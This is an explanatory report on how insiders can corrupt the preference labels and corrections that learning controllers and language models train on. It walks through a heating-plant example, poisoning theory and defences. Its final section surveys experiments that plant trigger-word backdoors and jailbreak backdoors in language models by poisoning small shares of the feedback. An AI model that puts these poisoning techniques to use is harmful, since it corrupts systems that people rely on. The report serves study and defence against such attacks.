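# Insider manipulation of the human feedback that deployed learning systems train on

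## How controllers learn from people, and who can tamper with the signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine on people's judgements of its behaviour. Engineers use it where good behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula. People compare two examples of the machine's behaviour and pick the better one, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and the machine then trains to do whatever that model scores highly. The method is best known from chatbots, but researchers also use it on robots and vehicles. A related family of methods uses corrections, where an operator briefly takes over the controls and the machine later trains on what the operator did.

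A *learning controller* is a system, such as a plant, robot or software agent, that acts on its surroundings and whose behaviour changes with data gathered while it is in use. The *feedback channel* consists of the people, accounts, interfaces and data stores through which human judgements reach its training. *Poisoning* is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what a model learns. Insider manipulation of feedback is poisoning by someone who has a legitimate place in the channel, or who uses the account of someone who does. It can take the form of *slow drift*, in which small changes add up to a large one.

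### A heating plant with twenty operators

A district heating plant could run its boilers with a learning controller. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes the general setup, in which a controller reads the state of the process, such as its temperatures, and chooses a control input, such as a valve position. Each step carries a penalty for missing a target or for using energy. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into control inputs, and reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the lowest total penalty over time.

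In the heating plant, the cost is hard to measure. Fuel has a price, but no meter measures boiler wear. Every cold start strains the metal a little, and the plant pays for it years later, when a tube cracks. The plant therefore asks its operators to judge the wear.

Twenty operators each give 50 comparisons a week, 1,000 in all. In each comparison, an operator sees two ways of running the plant over the same hours and picks the better one. Most comparisons concern routine matters, but 100 concern the trade-off between fuel cost and boiler wear, or five per operator if the schedule spreads them evenly. In one of these, option A might save fuel by letting a boiler go cold overnight and firing it hard at five in the morning, while option B reduces wear by keeping it warm on a low flame. Every week the plant retrains the controller and deploys the new version.

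The weekly cycle has a precedent. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites language-model developers who typically repeated the whole process each week, using crowdworkers to collect new comparisons for each new model.

### From a comparison to a new version

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) divides RLHF into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model, and optimising the policy. In practice, developers repeat these steps or run them at the same time.

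Collecting feedback can be very simple. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which popularised the present method, a person watched two short clips of behaviour and could prefer either one, call them equally good, or say they could not be compared. An "equal" answer counted half for each clip, and an incomparable pair was left out of the database, so even declining to answer had some effect on the data. A *preference label* is a stored judgement that one of two outputs or trajectories is better than the other.

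The *reward model* trains on these labels to score behaviour. Nearly all such models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores. If R(A) and R(B) are the scores of the two options, the probability that a person prefers A is a logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' Elo points gives the chance that one beats the other. For behaviour that unfolds over time, R is a sum of rewards. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026), which applies the method to ethical choices by self-driving cars, adds up the reward of every state and action in each of two drives and puts the difference between the totals into the formula.

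Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 about 95%. Training starts from the recorded labels and searches for the scores that make them most probable. If the 100 trade-off comparisons all pose the same choice and the operators choose A in 75 of them, the best-fitting lead for A is the natural logarithm of 75/25, or about 1.10.

The formula has no term for who gave each label. Fifteen operators who always choose A and five who always choose B produce the same lead for A as twenty operators who each choose A three times in four, so the pooled labels don't show whether operators disagree with each other or are each inconsistent. The standard set-up assumes a single human with consistent preferences, and Casper and colleagues note that this departs from reality in several ways.

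Developers then train the policy to earn a high reward, usually with a penalty for straying far from an earlier reference version. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the reference version's probability for each output by exp(reward/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the plant's reference version was indifferent between A and B, a reward lead of 1.10 for A gives odds of 3 to 1 for A when β is 1, 9 to 1 when β is 0.5, and about 59,000 to 1 when β is 0.1. Real training stops short of the exact solution but moves in the same direction, so with a weak penalty, a three-quarters majority for A among the operators can lead the controller to choose A almost every time.

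*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rearranges that solution so that the policy's own probabilities take the place of the reward, then fits the policy directly to the preference labels. DPO therefore has no separate reward model for an auditor to examine.

The last step is putting the new version into use. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) separate acting from training. Recorded experience can produce candidate weights (the numbers that fix a model's behaviour), but these need validation before release, and releasing them does not by itself switch a robot over to them. A plant that retrains weekly has an obvious time to validate each version, but the time is less obvious in other designs. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) compares periodic retraining, which starts afresh each time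 on all the data gathered so far, with an online method that adjusts the models incrementally as choices come in. More frequent retraining improves results but soon becomes expensive, and the incremental method avoids that expense. It also makes versions harder to tell apart, so its operator has to decide when to set checkpoints for review.

### Learning from corrections

A *correction* is an override, takeover or edited action that the system later learns from. The simplest way to use a correction is to raise the probability that the policy will take the human's action in that situation. The other way is to treat the correction as a comparison in which the human's action was better than the machine's.

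The system in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) shows the supervisor the machine's predicted path, and the supervisor steps in if it looks bad. The system stores the human action for copying. It also records "human action preferred to machine action" for the present state and for each of several predicted states, so one intervention produces a batch of labels. Cai and colleagues show that the number of predicted states must be a compromise, because using too few leaves out many dangerous states, while using too many applies the correction where the person might have acted differently. They tested the method on simulated driving and robot manipulation, with both human participants and neural networks as supervisors.

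People also react late. *ChairNav* (2026) trained a robotic wheelchair on 1,117 takeovers by its users, totaling 0.48 hours of driving, or about 1.5 seconds each. By the time a user grabs the controls, the mistake has already happened, so the method assigns the preference to the moments before the takeover and trains with a form of DPO. Choosing how far back to go requires guessing what the user was objecting to.

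*Training in Deployment* (Gu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the shortest loop from operator to machine. A two-armed robot does tasks such as folding towels and packing a chain into a box, while an operator watches and takes over when needed. The learner publishes a new version after every five accepted episodes, and a whole session takes less than an hour. New data from the session gets five times the weight of the older demonstrations. The system also balances human and machine actions within the new data, so that the robot's own actions do not outweigh the rare interventions.

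The operator in this design supplies the corrective movements and also confirms by hand whether each episode succeeded. Only confirmed successes enter the training data. The log marks each stretch of action as human or machine, and Gu and colleagues state that this mark records only the source of an action, not its quality. Yet when the robot works alone, the system sets it to the "human" mode so that it acts as the people in the data did. This is sensible if the operators are good. *ROVE* (2026), on humanoid robots, assumes that human interventions vary in quality because complicated machines are hard to steer. Neither system is designed to handle an operator who deliberately corrects badly.

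### Insiders, contractors and borrowed accounts

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. It covers careless and accidental harm as well as intentional harm. The U.S. Secret Service's *Insider Threat Study*, whose first report appeared in 2004, covered only current, former or contract employees who intentionally exceeded or misused their authorised access. This narrower sense suits feedback better, so *insider* here means a current or former employee or contractor who misuses access that the organisation legitimately granted.

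Most of the cases in that first report, which covered banks and other financial institutions, involved people with minimal technical skills, and giving feedback by choosing A over B requires none.

Contractors have the same kind of access as employees but a looser tie to the organisation. They are often the main workforce in rating work, though CISA's category for contractors and vendors, "third-party threats", makes them sound marginal. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that OpenAI has thousands of contractors.

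A *compromised account* is an authorised rater's or operator's account that someone else uses after theft, sale or rental. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a trade in such accounts on Facebook and WhatsApp, many of them for Outlier, a platform that pays people to train AI models. An account holder in a high-wage country lets a hidden worker elsewhere do the tasks, and the two split the pay. One worker in Kenya said the owner of a Canadian account gave him half. The motive in these cases is wages, and the investigation doesn't show anyone steering a model, but the client no longer knows whose judgement it is buying. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it deactivates suspicious accounts as necessary. Rental involves both an insider, the owner who misuses granted access, and an outsider, who does the work.

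The people who assign items to raters also belong on the list, even if they never change a label. In *Feedback Gerrymandering*, Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) tested whether such a person can steer a model while every rater answers truthfully. Using existing judgements of chatbot safety, they simulated a scheduler who knew how each person had judged earlier items. Each rater's workload, the number of judgements per item and the gender mix of each panel stayed the same. In one split of the data, the share of new responses that the trained model flagged as unsafe rose from 15.64% under a neutral assignment to 72.37%. In another, it rose only from zero to 5.02%. On ratings of road hazards in videos, the scheduler could move the model's scores by about three and a half points out of 100 in either direction. These results come from recorded judgements rather than a live operation, and the size of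 the effect depends heavily on the data. Still, the planner who decides which operators see the plant's 100 trade-off comparisons has some power over the controller, and counting each operator's contributions would not reveal its use.

### Why a label can be wrong

Suppose one of the twenty operators picks the fuel-saving option much more often than the others. He may not be paying attention. Casper and colleagues point out that employers often pay raters per example, which rewards cutting corners. The contractors in Cox's report lost their jobs for letting AI do work that humans were supposed to do, which is a shortcut rather than sabotage. Careless raters may not form a separate group that a manager could remove. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) measured how inconsistently individual annotators judged harmful content and found a continuous spread, with no gap between good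 and bad annotators. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that the same rater may also judge differently under different working conditions, so an operator whose labels shift over a month may have moved to the night shift.

Feedback may also differ because people disagree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) examined experts rating AI responses on mental health and traced their disagreements to different clinical philosophies, which averaging cannot reconcile. Similarly, someone who has spent ten years repairing boilers will see the plant's five o'clock cold start differently from someone who answers for the fuel budget, and either may be right.

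Strategic voting is less innocent. An operator who believes that the plant wastes fuel might choose A even when he thinks B is better, to pull the average his way. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study this kind of misreporting in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A training method is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. The existing methods they examined are not strategyproof, and in the worst case a single strategic labeller can make the learned policy almost arbitrarily bad. They also prove that with k labellers, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best achievable average benefit, or a twentieth for twenty operators. These are worst-case results in a simplified model with linear rewards. Under extra assumptions, the paper offers a median-based method that is nearly strategyproof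 and sacrifices much less of the benefit.

Deliberate manipulation serves a purpose that the organisation would reject if it knew. For example, the operator may choose A because a boiler-repair firm pays him to, or because he has a grievance and wants the boilers to fail. The simplest form is *label flipping*, recording the opposite of the honest preference without changing the items compared. A strategic voter may also flip labels, but for a different purpose. The database records only the choice, so an unusual pattern can justify an inquiry but cannot establish the motive. Rex Booth, the security chief of the identity-management firm SailPoint, says of insiders in general that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is "incredibly difficult" to tell malice from a mistake or a compromised account (SecureWorld, *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*).

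### What sets this channel apart

Most security controls look for activity that should not be happening, but an insider can tamper with feedback while doing their assigned job. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends watching feedback for signs such as machine-like timing or a sudden 400% rise in five-star ratings from one region. These checks are useful against scripts and crowds of fake users, but less useful against an operator who gives fifty comparisons a week, because the plant pays the operator to give them.

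Doubtful work is usually checked against the right answer, but nobody has one for the trade-off comparisons. If the plant could put a price on boiler wear, it would have written that price into the controller instead of asking the operators. Even where right answers exist, people miss them. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which evaluators with unlimited time overlooked more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries. Gold items, which are comparisons that already have a trusted answer and are mixed into normal work, help only where someone can supply that answer.

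Closing an insider's account when they leave stops new labels but doesn't remove the old ones from the training data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), each round mixed new comparisons with the existing data and trained fresh models on all of it. The developers of Llama 2, Meta's language model, started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the mixture throughout. If the heating plant also keeps its old labels, one from March still affects the controller in December. To remove that influence, the plant needs a *provenance record*, a tamper-evident log of who supplied each label, when, through which account, and which model version was trained on it. The plant then has to retrain without that person's labels. Some of the influence may remain even then, because the honest operators have meanwhile been comparing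 behaviour that the biased versions produced.

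## What theory says about the effect of false labels

The heating plant collects 100 comparisons a week on the trade-off between fuel cost and boiler wear. Suppose honest operators choose A, the fuel-saving option, with probability p. A share s of the labels comes from people who always choose B, perhaps because a fuel supplier pays them. The expected share of labels for A is then

(1 − s)p

The Bradley-Terry model gives the higher score to whichever option wins more than half of the comparisons. The learned preference therefore reverses when (1 − s)p drops below one half, which happens when

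s > 1 − 1/(2p)

If honest operators choose A 70% of the time, the threshold is about 29%. If they choose it 55% of the time, the threshold is about 9%. Close judgements therefore take fewer false labels to reverse. They are also the judgements for which a plant most needs human feedback, since an obvious choice doesn't require asking many operators.

If honest operators choose A 70% of the time, thirty false-feedback votes for B each week would be enough to give B a majority. The other 70 labels on boiler wear would contain about 49 votes for A and 21 for B, so B would win by about 51 to 49. Those thirty labels are 30% of the week's labels on boiler wear, but only 3% of all the labels the plant collects. About 21 of them are actually false, because an honest operator would have chosen B in about nine of the thirty anyway. An auditor who sampled from the whole week's labels would be looking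 for roughly 21 wrong answers in 1,000. The plant therefore has to count labels by subject, because averages over all labels don't show this concentration.

The schedule determines how many operators it would take to supply the thirty labels. If every operator gets five trade-off comparisons, six would have to act together. One operator would control 5% of the labels and could reverse the preference only if honest support for A were below about 53%. But an uneven schedule could give one operator thirty trade-off comparisons.

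False labels change the controller's behaviour well before they reverse the preference. With honest support at 70%, A's reward lead is about 0.85. Twenty labels that all favour B cut it to 0.24. If the penalty strength β is 0.1 and the reference version is equally likely to choose A or B, the exact solution then favours A by 11 to 1 instead of 4,800 to 1. Chance can also reverse a close judgement. When honest support is 55%, sampling alone gives B a majority in roughly one week in seven, so a single week with a majority for B is weak evidence of tampering.

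### Random mistakes do less damage

If every label has the same chance ε of being wrong, whichever option it favours, A's expected share becomes

1/2 + (p − 1/2)(1 − 2ε)

Flipping labels at random shrinks answer A's lead over answer B but doesn't reverse it as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. If 70% of the honest labels favor A, flipping a random 30% of all labels leaves A with 58% of the votes. Replacing the same share with votes for B leaves A with 49%.

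Random errors are also easier to correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that subtracts the expected contribution of the flipped labels and divides the result by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the error rate. The correction requires knowing ε and fails when ε is one half, because the labels then carry no information. The guide puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%.

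False labels that are always B violate the assumption behind this correction, because the errors all favor B. *Learning with Noisy Labels*, by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, covers this case with a more general model, in which the chance of a flip depends on the true label. A vote for A becomes a vote for B with probability s, and a vote for B never changes. A plant that knew s could divide A's observed share by 1 − s to recover A's true share, but it doesn't know s, and an insider has good reason to hide it.

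### Bounds on the number of flips

The plant example has one question and one score, but real reward models score many situations through shared features, so a false label about one situation can affect others. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) studies the smallest change in labels that would lead training to a chosen reward function. The attacker is an annotator who can change labels but not the outputs being compared. The reward is a weighted sum of n fixed features, and the model trains on N comparisons.

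Training in this setting reduces the N labels to n totals, one for each feature. Any two sets of labels with the same totals produce the same reward model. If the plant's 100 trade-off comparisons all pose the same choice, for example, the only total that matters is the number of votes for A, so it makes no difference which 21 labels are false. An investigator therefore cannot tell from the model which labels changed it.

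The bounds follow from this. Let Δ be a list of label changes that would produce the unwanted reward function, with one entry per comparison. Let PΔ be the part of Δ that affects the totals (P is the orthogonal projection onto the row space of the matrix of feature differences). Measured in flips, the minimum cost is at least

(sum of the squared entries of PΔ) / (largest absolute entry of PΔ)

and at most the cost of Δ itself. The upper bound falls to the size of PΔ when the resulting labels are still valid probabilities. On synthetic data, the lower bound and the size of PΔ differed by a factor of three or four.

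When N is much larger than n, most of Δ may have no effect on the totals, and the number of false labels needed can be far below the obvious estimate. In the synthetic tests, this began to matter at about five comparisons per feature. A controller with a few dozen features and 52,000 labels a year would be well past that point. Richer features raise the number of false labels needed if they stay fixed during training. A defender can also use the lower bound to work out which reward functions remain possible if k of the labels come from someone untrustworthy.

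These results assume that the attacker knows the model and can change label probabilities by fractions, and that the learner finds the exact optimum. Kusaka and colleagues also tested language models, where the reduction in flips reached about 30% on the largest dataset and disappeared when there were more features than comparisons.

### Certificates that an attack cannot succeed

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) gives conditions that guarantee an attack is impossible. They apply to DPO on a fixed dataset with log-linear policies, in which the log-probability of an action is a weighted sum of features plus a normalising term. For these policies, flipping a label shifts the training gradient (the direction in which training pushes the model) by an amount that depends on the two options compared but not on how far training has got.

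Training settles on an unwanted policy only if the flipped labels cancel the gradient that honest labels would produce there. Let G be the length of that gradient. If no feature vector is longer than 1, each flip changes the gradient by at most 2β, so cancelling it completely takes at least G/(2β) flips. An attacker who accepts a remaining gradient of length r needs at least (G − r)/(2β) flips.

A sharper test takes account of direction. Let B be the largest shift from any one flip, and let μ measure how closely the two most similar shifts line up, from 0 for perpendicular to 1 for parallel. No attack with K flips can succeed if

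(G − r)² > B²(K + μK(K − 1))

With B equal to 1, thirty perpendicular shifts can cancel a gradient of length at most 5.5. The limit rises to about 14 if μ is 0.2, and to 30 if the shifts are parallel. The plant's trade-off comparisons all concern the same choice, so their shifts are nearly parallel. The certificate is therefore weakest for these comparisons, which the plant most needs to protect.

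Each certificate also applies to only one unwanted policy, so the plant would have to list the policies it wants to prevent, such as keeping every boiler warm all night. Failing the test does not mean that an attack exists. Finding the smallest successful set of label flips is NP-hard in general, but this offers little protection because approximate methods recovered planted attacks in small samples of real preference data.

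### Adding comparisons

Some insiders can create new data as well as label what the system shows them. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analyses an attacker who adds comparisons to an existing dataset to teach the learner a chosen policy. This is closer to the position of an operator who corrects the machine by taking over, because each takeover adds an action that the machine had not proposed. But the attacker in the theorems has more freedom than any operator, because he knows the learner and the existing data and can construct a pair of options with any difference in features he wants.

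Yang and colleagues' upper bounds on the number of added comparisons grow in proportion to the existing data. These bounds show only that this many comparisons are enough for an attack, although the paper describes them as showing that an attacker needs that many. The lower bound for DPO falls as the dataset grows, and eventually doesn't rule out even the smallest attack. A large archive may well make this kind of attack harder, but the theorems don't prove that it must. They also suggest that DPO resists the attack better than RLHF when the unwanted policy is far from the reference policy.

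### What robust training guarantees

Several methods try to learn well from data with false labels. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2025) try to find a near-optimal policy when someone has tampered with a fixed fraction of the comparisons, either by flipping labels or by altering the recorded behaviour.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) gives the most direct guarantees for DPO. The defender assumes that at most K of N labels are false and scores each comparison by how much flipping its label would shift the gradient. The score is the same whichever response was labeled as preferred. One version of the method removes the K comparisons with the highest scores, and a softer version gives them less weight, but neither is designed to identify the false labels.

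For the version that removes comparisons, the theorem limits how far the training gradient can stray from the one that clean data would give. The error is at most the bias from discarding good data plus

Kδ/(N − K)

where δ is the highest score among the comparisons that remain. Dividing the total by a curvature constant limits how far the model's parameters can end up from those of clean training, however long training runs. The limit assumes log-linear policies and training that stays within a bounded region. The constant is small when the data say little about some direction in feature space, so the guarantee is weak for any subject on which the plant has few comparisons.

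Removing comparisons helps when a few have much higher scores than the rest. If all 1,000 of the plant's weekly comparisons had the same score, removing 30 would give an error bound about three times the worst case for ordinary DPO. The method could also make the boiler problem worse. If the trade-off comparisons had the highest scores, it might discard 30 of their honest labels and leave 70 labels, of which 30 are always for B. A's share would then fall from 49% to 40%.

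In an experiment with 30% of 160,000 labels flipped, concentrated on the highest-scoring pairs, removal cut the divergence from the clean policy from 0.155 to 0.018. Against a targeted attack, the divergence was 0.118 with removal plus a penalty for moving away from the reference version, and 0.130 with the penalty alone. In tests on three datasets with fewer flips, the bias the defence introduced could outweigh the harm it prevented. The guarantee also does not hold if more than K labels are flipped, and a plant that suspects an insider has no obvious way to choose K.

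### Raters who want their own way

A rater who exaggerates doesn't need the knowledge that these attackers have. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that, in a standard model of pooled RLHF, a rater can generally gain by overstating how strongly he prefers one option to another. A larger exaggeration always gains him more, so there is no best report. In the plant, an operator who would honestly choose A in three of his five comparisons might choose it in all five without any single answer looking unreasonable.

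*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a related incentive to give false labels, which arises from how reward models combine the preferences of people with different unstated concerns. The combined ranking resembles a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how many others each voter ranks below it. A voter can help his favourite under this rule by falsely ranking its closest rival low. The survey therefore treats the choice of questions, incentives and aggregation rules as part of the defence.

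Strategyproof training removes the gain from lying, but its benefit is limited in the worst case. Kleine Buening and colleagues derive this limit from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem in voting theory, which shows, roughly, that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. A plant that always followed the same one of its twenty operators would give none of them a reason to lie, but it would ignore the other nineteen.

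Their median-based method avoids this by fitting a reward model to each rater separately and taking the median weight for each feature. It then looks for a policy that does well even under the least favourable weights consistent with the data. With d features, k raters and n comparisons per rater, the possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n). The loss in policy quality scales as

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

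leaving out constants, logarithms and factors for how well each rater's data cover the possible policies. With twenty operators, the second term drops below 1 only after 400 comparisons per operator for each feature. At five trade-off comparisons a week, that would take 80 weeks for a single feature.

The method also assumes that a policy can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. A policy for a boiler plant cannot do that if saving fuel means more cold starts. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) offers a weaker guarantee, which limits how much a group can gain by misreporting but does not eliminate that gain.

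*The Alignment Game* (2025) seems to contradict these results, because neither of the two parties it models can gain by misreporting their preferences. In the model, both parties' preferences repeatedly filter a system's output before it trains on that output again, and the parties' influence comes from the dynamics of this repeated filtering. The result differs because each party cares about the distribution that the process eventually reaches, and the system does not pool the two sets of preferences into one reward. A defender therefore has to analyse the aggregation rule their system actually uses.

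Strategyproofness offers limited help against sabotage. It ensures that people gain nothing by misreporting what they want, but a bribed operator may want the outcome he was paid to promote. Taking the median of the feedback can still limit his influence, as long as enough of the others are honest.

### Changing the weights over time

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give accurate raters more influence as evidence accumulates. In each round, raters state how likely it is that one output is better than another. The system combines their answers, trains and deploys a new version, and then learns from customers which output was really better. It multiplies each rater's weight by

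1 − α × (average squared error)

where α sets the speed of adjustment. Stating one's true belief gives the lowest expected squared error, so raters who want to keep their weight should tell the truth. After T rounds, the accumulated loss compared with following the best single rater is of order √T, so the average loss per round tends to zero. Hao and Duan prove that plain averaging does not achieve this, and nor does taking the median answer in each round.

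Suppose the plant used this rule for a year and A was better in 70% of cases. With the recommended α for twenty operators and 52 rounds, an operator who always reported certainty in B would have about 29% of an honest colleague's weight after ten weeks. If he did this only on the trade-off comparisons, and was as accurate as his colleagues on everything else, he would still have about 55% at the end of the year. Keeping separate weights for each subject would address this.

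The rule also works only if the right answer is available after each round. Customers may reveal which summary they prefer, but the plant has no such answer for boiler wear. The proof also doesn't cover a rater who cares more about a particular outcome than about the weight given to his ratings. There are similar difficulties in experiments with robots that learn how far to trust each teacher.

### When the controller keeps retraining

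Most of these theorems describe one training run on a fixed set of comparisons, but in a plant that retrains every week, each version affects the next week's evidence. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that collects comparisons only when it is uncertain and reuses its earlier estimates. Once false labels have made good options look poor, the learner tries them less often, so the attacker has less left to falsify. The attacker in this paper can intercept every comparison, which is far more than one operator could do. The proposed defence raises the estimated reward of options in proportion to what an attacker could have taken away, so that the learner keeps trying them. It works only against an attacker with a limited budget.

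Keeping old labels can protect the plant against false ones. Suppose it has 5,000 honest trade-off labels, 70% of which favour A, when a group of insiders starts supplying 30 of each week's 100 new labels, always choosing B. If the plant weights all labels equally and the honest rate stays at 70%, B would take about 1,000 weeks to gain a majority of the archive. If the insiders supplied half of the new labels, it would take about 67 weeks. If the plant trained only on the latest week's labels, B would have a majority in the first week in either case. Giving recent data extra weight, as some robot systems do, speeds up learning but removes part of this protection.

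Guarantees that assume a fixed total number of flips also weaken over time. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) assumes at most C flips over the whole course of learning. Its method gives less weight to comparisons in areas where the learner knows little, and sets that weight before seeing the label. The objective is the average outcome in the worst fraction α of cases, and the penalty for false labels in the bound on accumulated loss is proportional to C/α. For the worst 5%, that penalty is twenty times what it would be for an ordinary average, while the part of the bound due to normal learning rises only about 4.5 times. This matters for boilers, where the harmful event is a rare cracked tube. An insider group that falsifies 21 labels a week reaches 1,092 in a year, so C keeps growing and the bound on the average loss never falls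 to zero.

*Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) models a repeated game against an attacker who adapts, rather than a single attack. Over T rounds, the defender's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed setting of the defence by an amount of order √T. That best setting may itself perform poorly. The attacker in this model also tampers with rewards directly rather than with preference labels.

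Impossibility results that assume the attacker knows the learner also apply to ordinary insiders who do not. If no set of thirty flipped labels can produce a policy, an operator who knows nothing about the training method cannot produce it with thirty flips either. But the attack that needs the fewest flips may be well beyond such an insider's ability.

The assumptions of linear rewards and log-linear policies are harder to drop. In a deep network, the features change during training and the effect of a flipped label depends on the model's current parameters, so nobody can calculate that effect once and rely on the result for later versions. Kusaka and colleagues show that changing features could make an attack much easier in the worst case, but they consider that case too pessimistic to describe practice. For a large network, the more reliable way to find the effect of false labels is to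 train on some and measure the result.

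## Experiments with false preference labels in language models

Researchers have been training language models on false preference labels since 2023. They usually take a public dataset of human preferences, corrupt part of it, train one model on the corrupted data and another on the original, and compare the two. These experiments don't depend on the theorems' assumptions of linear rewards and fixed features. Some attacks work when only 0.3% of the labels are corrupted, while others need 25% or more.

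Part of the reason is that the simulated attackers have very different powers. Some can only choose between two answers, as the heating plant's operators do. Others can also write the prompts, rewrite the answers or see the whole dataset. Several experiments plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain word or phrase, called the *trigger*. An operator who picks between two ready-made boiler schedules cannot insert a trigger, so a low figure from a backdoor experiment may not apply to him.

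### The first experiments

In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) flipped preference labels without changing the text. They used LLaMA-7B, a small language model from Meta, and a public dataset of about 330,000 comparisons labelled for harmlessness. They aimed to make the model write longer answers, which cost more because many providers charge by length. Flipping 5% of the labels with a selection method called RankPoison raised the average answer from 63 to 86 tokens (word fragments), and 73% of the answers were longer than the clean model's. With less careful selection, 57% were longer. The reward model's accuracy on safety comparisons fell by only about one percentage point. However, RankPoison assumes that the attacker can see the whole dataset, which ordinary raters cannot do.

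*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) tests an attack by an annotator who both writes prompts and labels the answers. The annotator tries to plant a secret word that makes the model comply with any harmful request. Rando and Tramèr used two LLaMA-2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and about 42,500 comparisons that Anthropic had collected. Corrupting 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212, cut the smaller reward model's accuracy on prompts containing the secret word from 73% to 43%. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall, so a routine test would not have detected the attack.

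The finished chatbot was harder to change. Its last stage of training used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The backdoor survived that stage only when about 5% of the data were false, or 3% if PPO made two passes through the data or the attacker concentrated on one harmful topic.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) added new comparisons with answers written to make the model mention a target, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, either favourably or unfavourably. These made up 1% of one dataset and 4.6% of another. The reward model and the language model were versions of Google's FLAN-T5 with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters respectively. The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of target, tone and dataset. In ten of the twelve favourable cases, at least 95% of the model's answers praised the target. Users would soon notice such a strong effect, because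 the chatbot would keep bringing up the target.

The lowest figure comes from Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*. They also changed only the labels, using LLaMA-7B and a dataset of 30,000 comparisons. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, about 90, reliably made the reward model favour a response it had originally scored lowest. In a test of the full RLHF process with 1% of labels flipped, the language model chose the attacker's response 93% of the time, compared with less than 1% without the attack.

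Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, ran the same attacks on 21 models. In one attack, they edited the preferred answers in 3% of the comparisons to mention a target and added a trigger to the prompts. The average increase in mentions when the trigger was present ranged from under one percentage point on one model to 82 on another. Larger models were not consistently safer. The increase was 67 points on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 12 on the 13-billion version, but in the Qwen-2.5 family it rose from 8 points on the smallest model to 78 on the largest.

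The other attack flipped labels and added a trigger in 5% of a different dataset. When the trigger was present, the helpfulness score fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, while the honesty score fell by no more than 12. An auditor who tested only for honesty could have missed most of the damage.

### DPO and the 0.5% result

Most of the early experiments trained a separate reward model. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested direct preference optimisation, which doesn't use one. They used three models with about 7 billion parameters each (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma) and the same Anthropic comparisons as Rando and Tramèr. They found that poisoning 0.5% of the data, about 212 comparisons, was enough to create a backdoor when the attacker selected the comparisons with the most influence on training.

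The evidence for an effect at 0.5% is weaker than for larger shares. GPT-4 rated Llama 2's answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, corrupting a selected 0.5% of comparisons produced a rating of 3.42, almost the same as corrupting 4% chosen at random. After two passes, the rating was only 2.09, against 1.99 for 0.5% chosen at random. On Mistral, a different measure of harm was 1.6 after five passes with 0.5% corrupted, 4.6 with 1% and 6.2 with 4%. Corrupting a small share can therefore have an effect, but a developer who trains for fewer passes may see little of it.

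A weaker penalty for moving away from the reference model also made the attack more effective, as one would expect from the boiler example.

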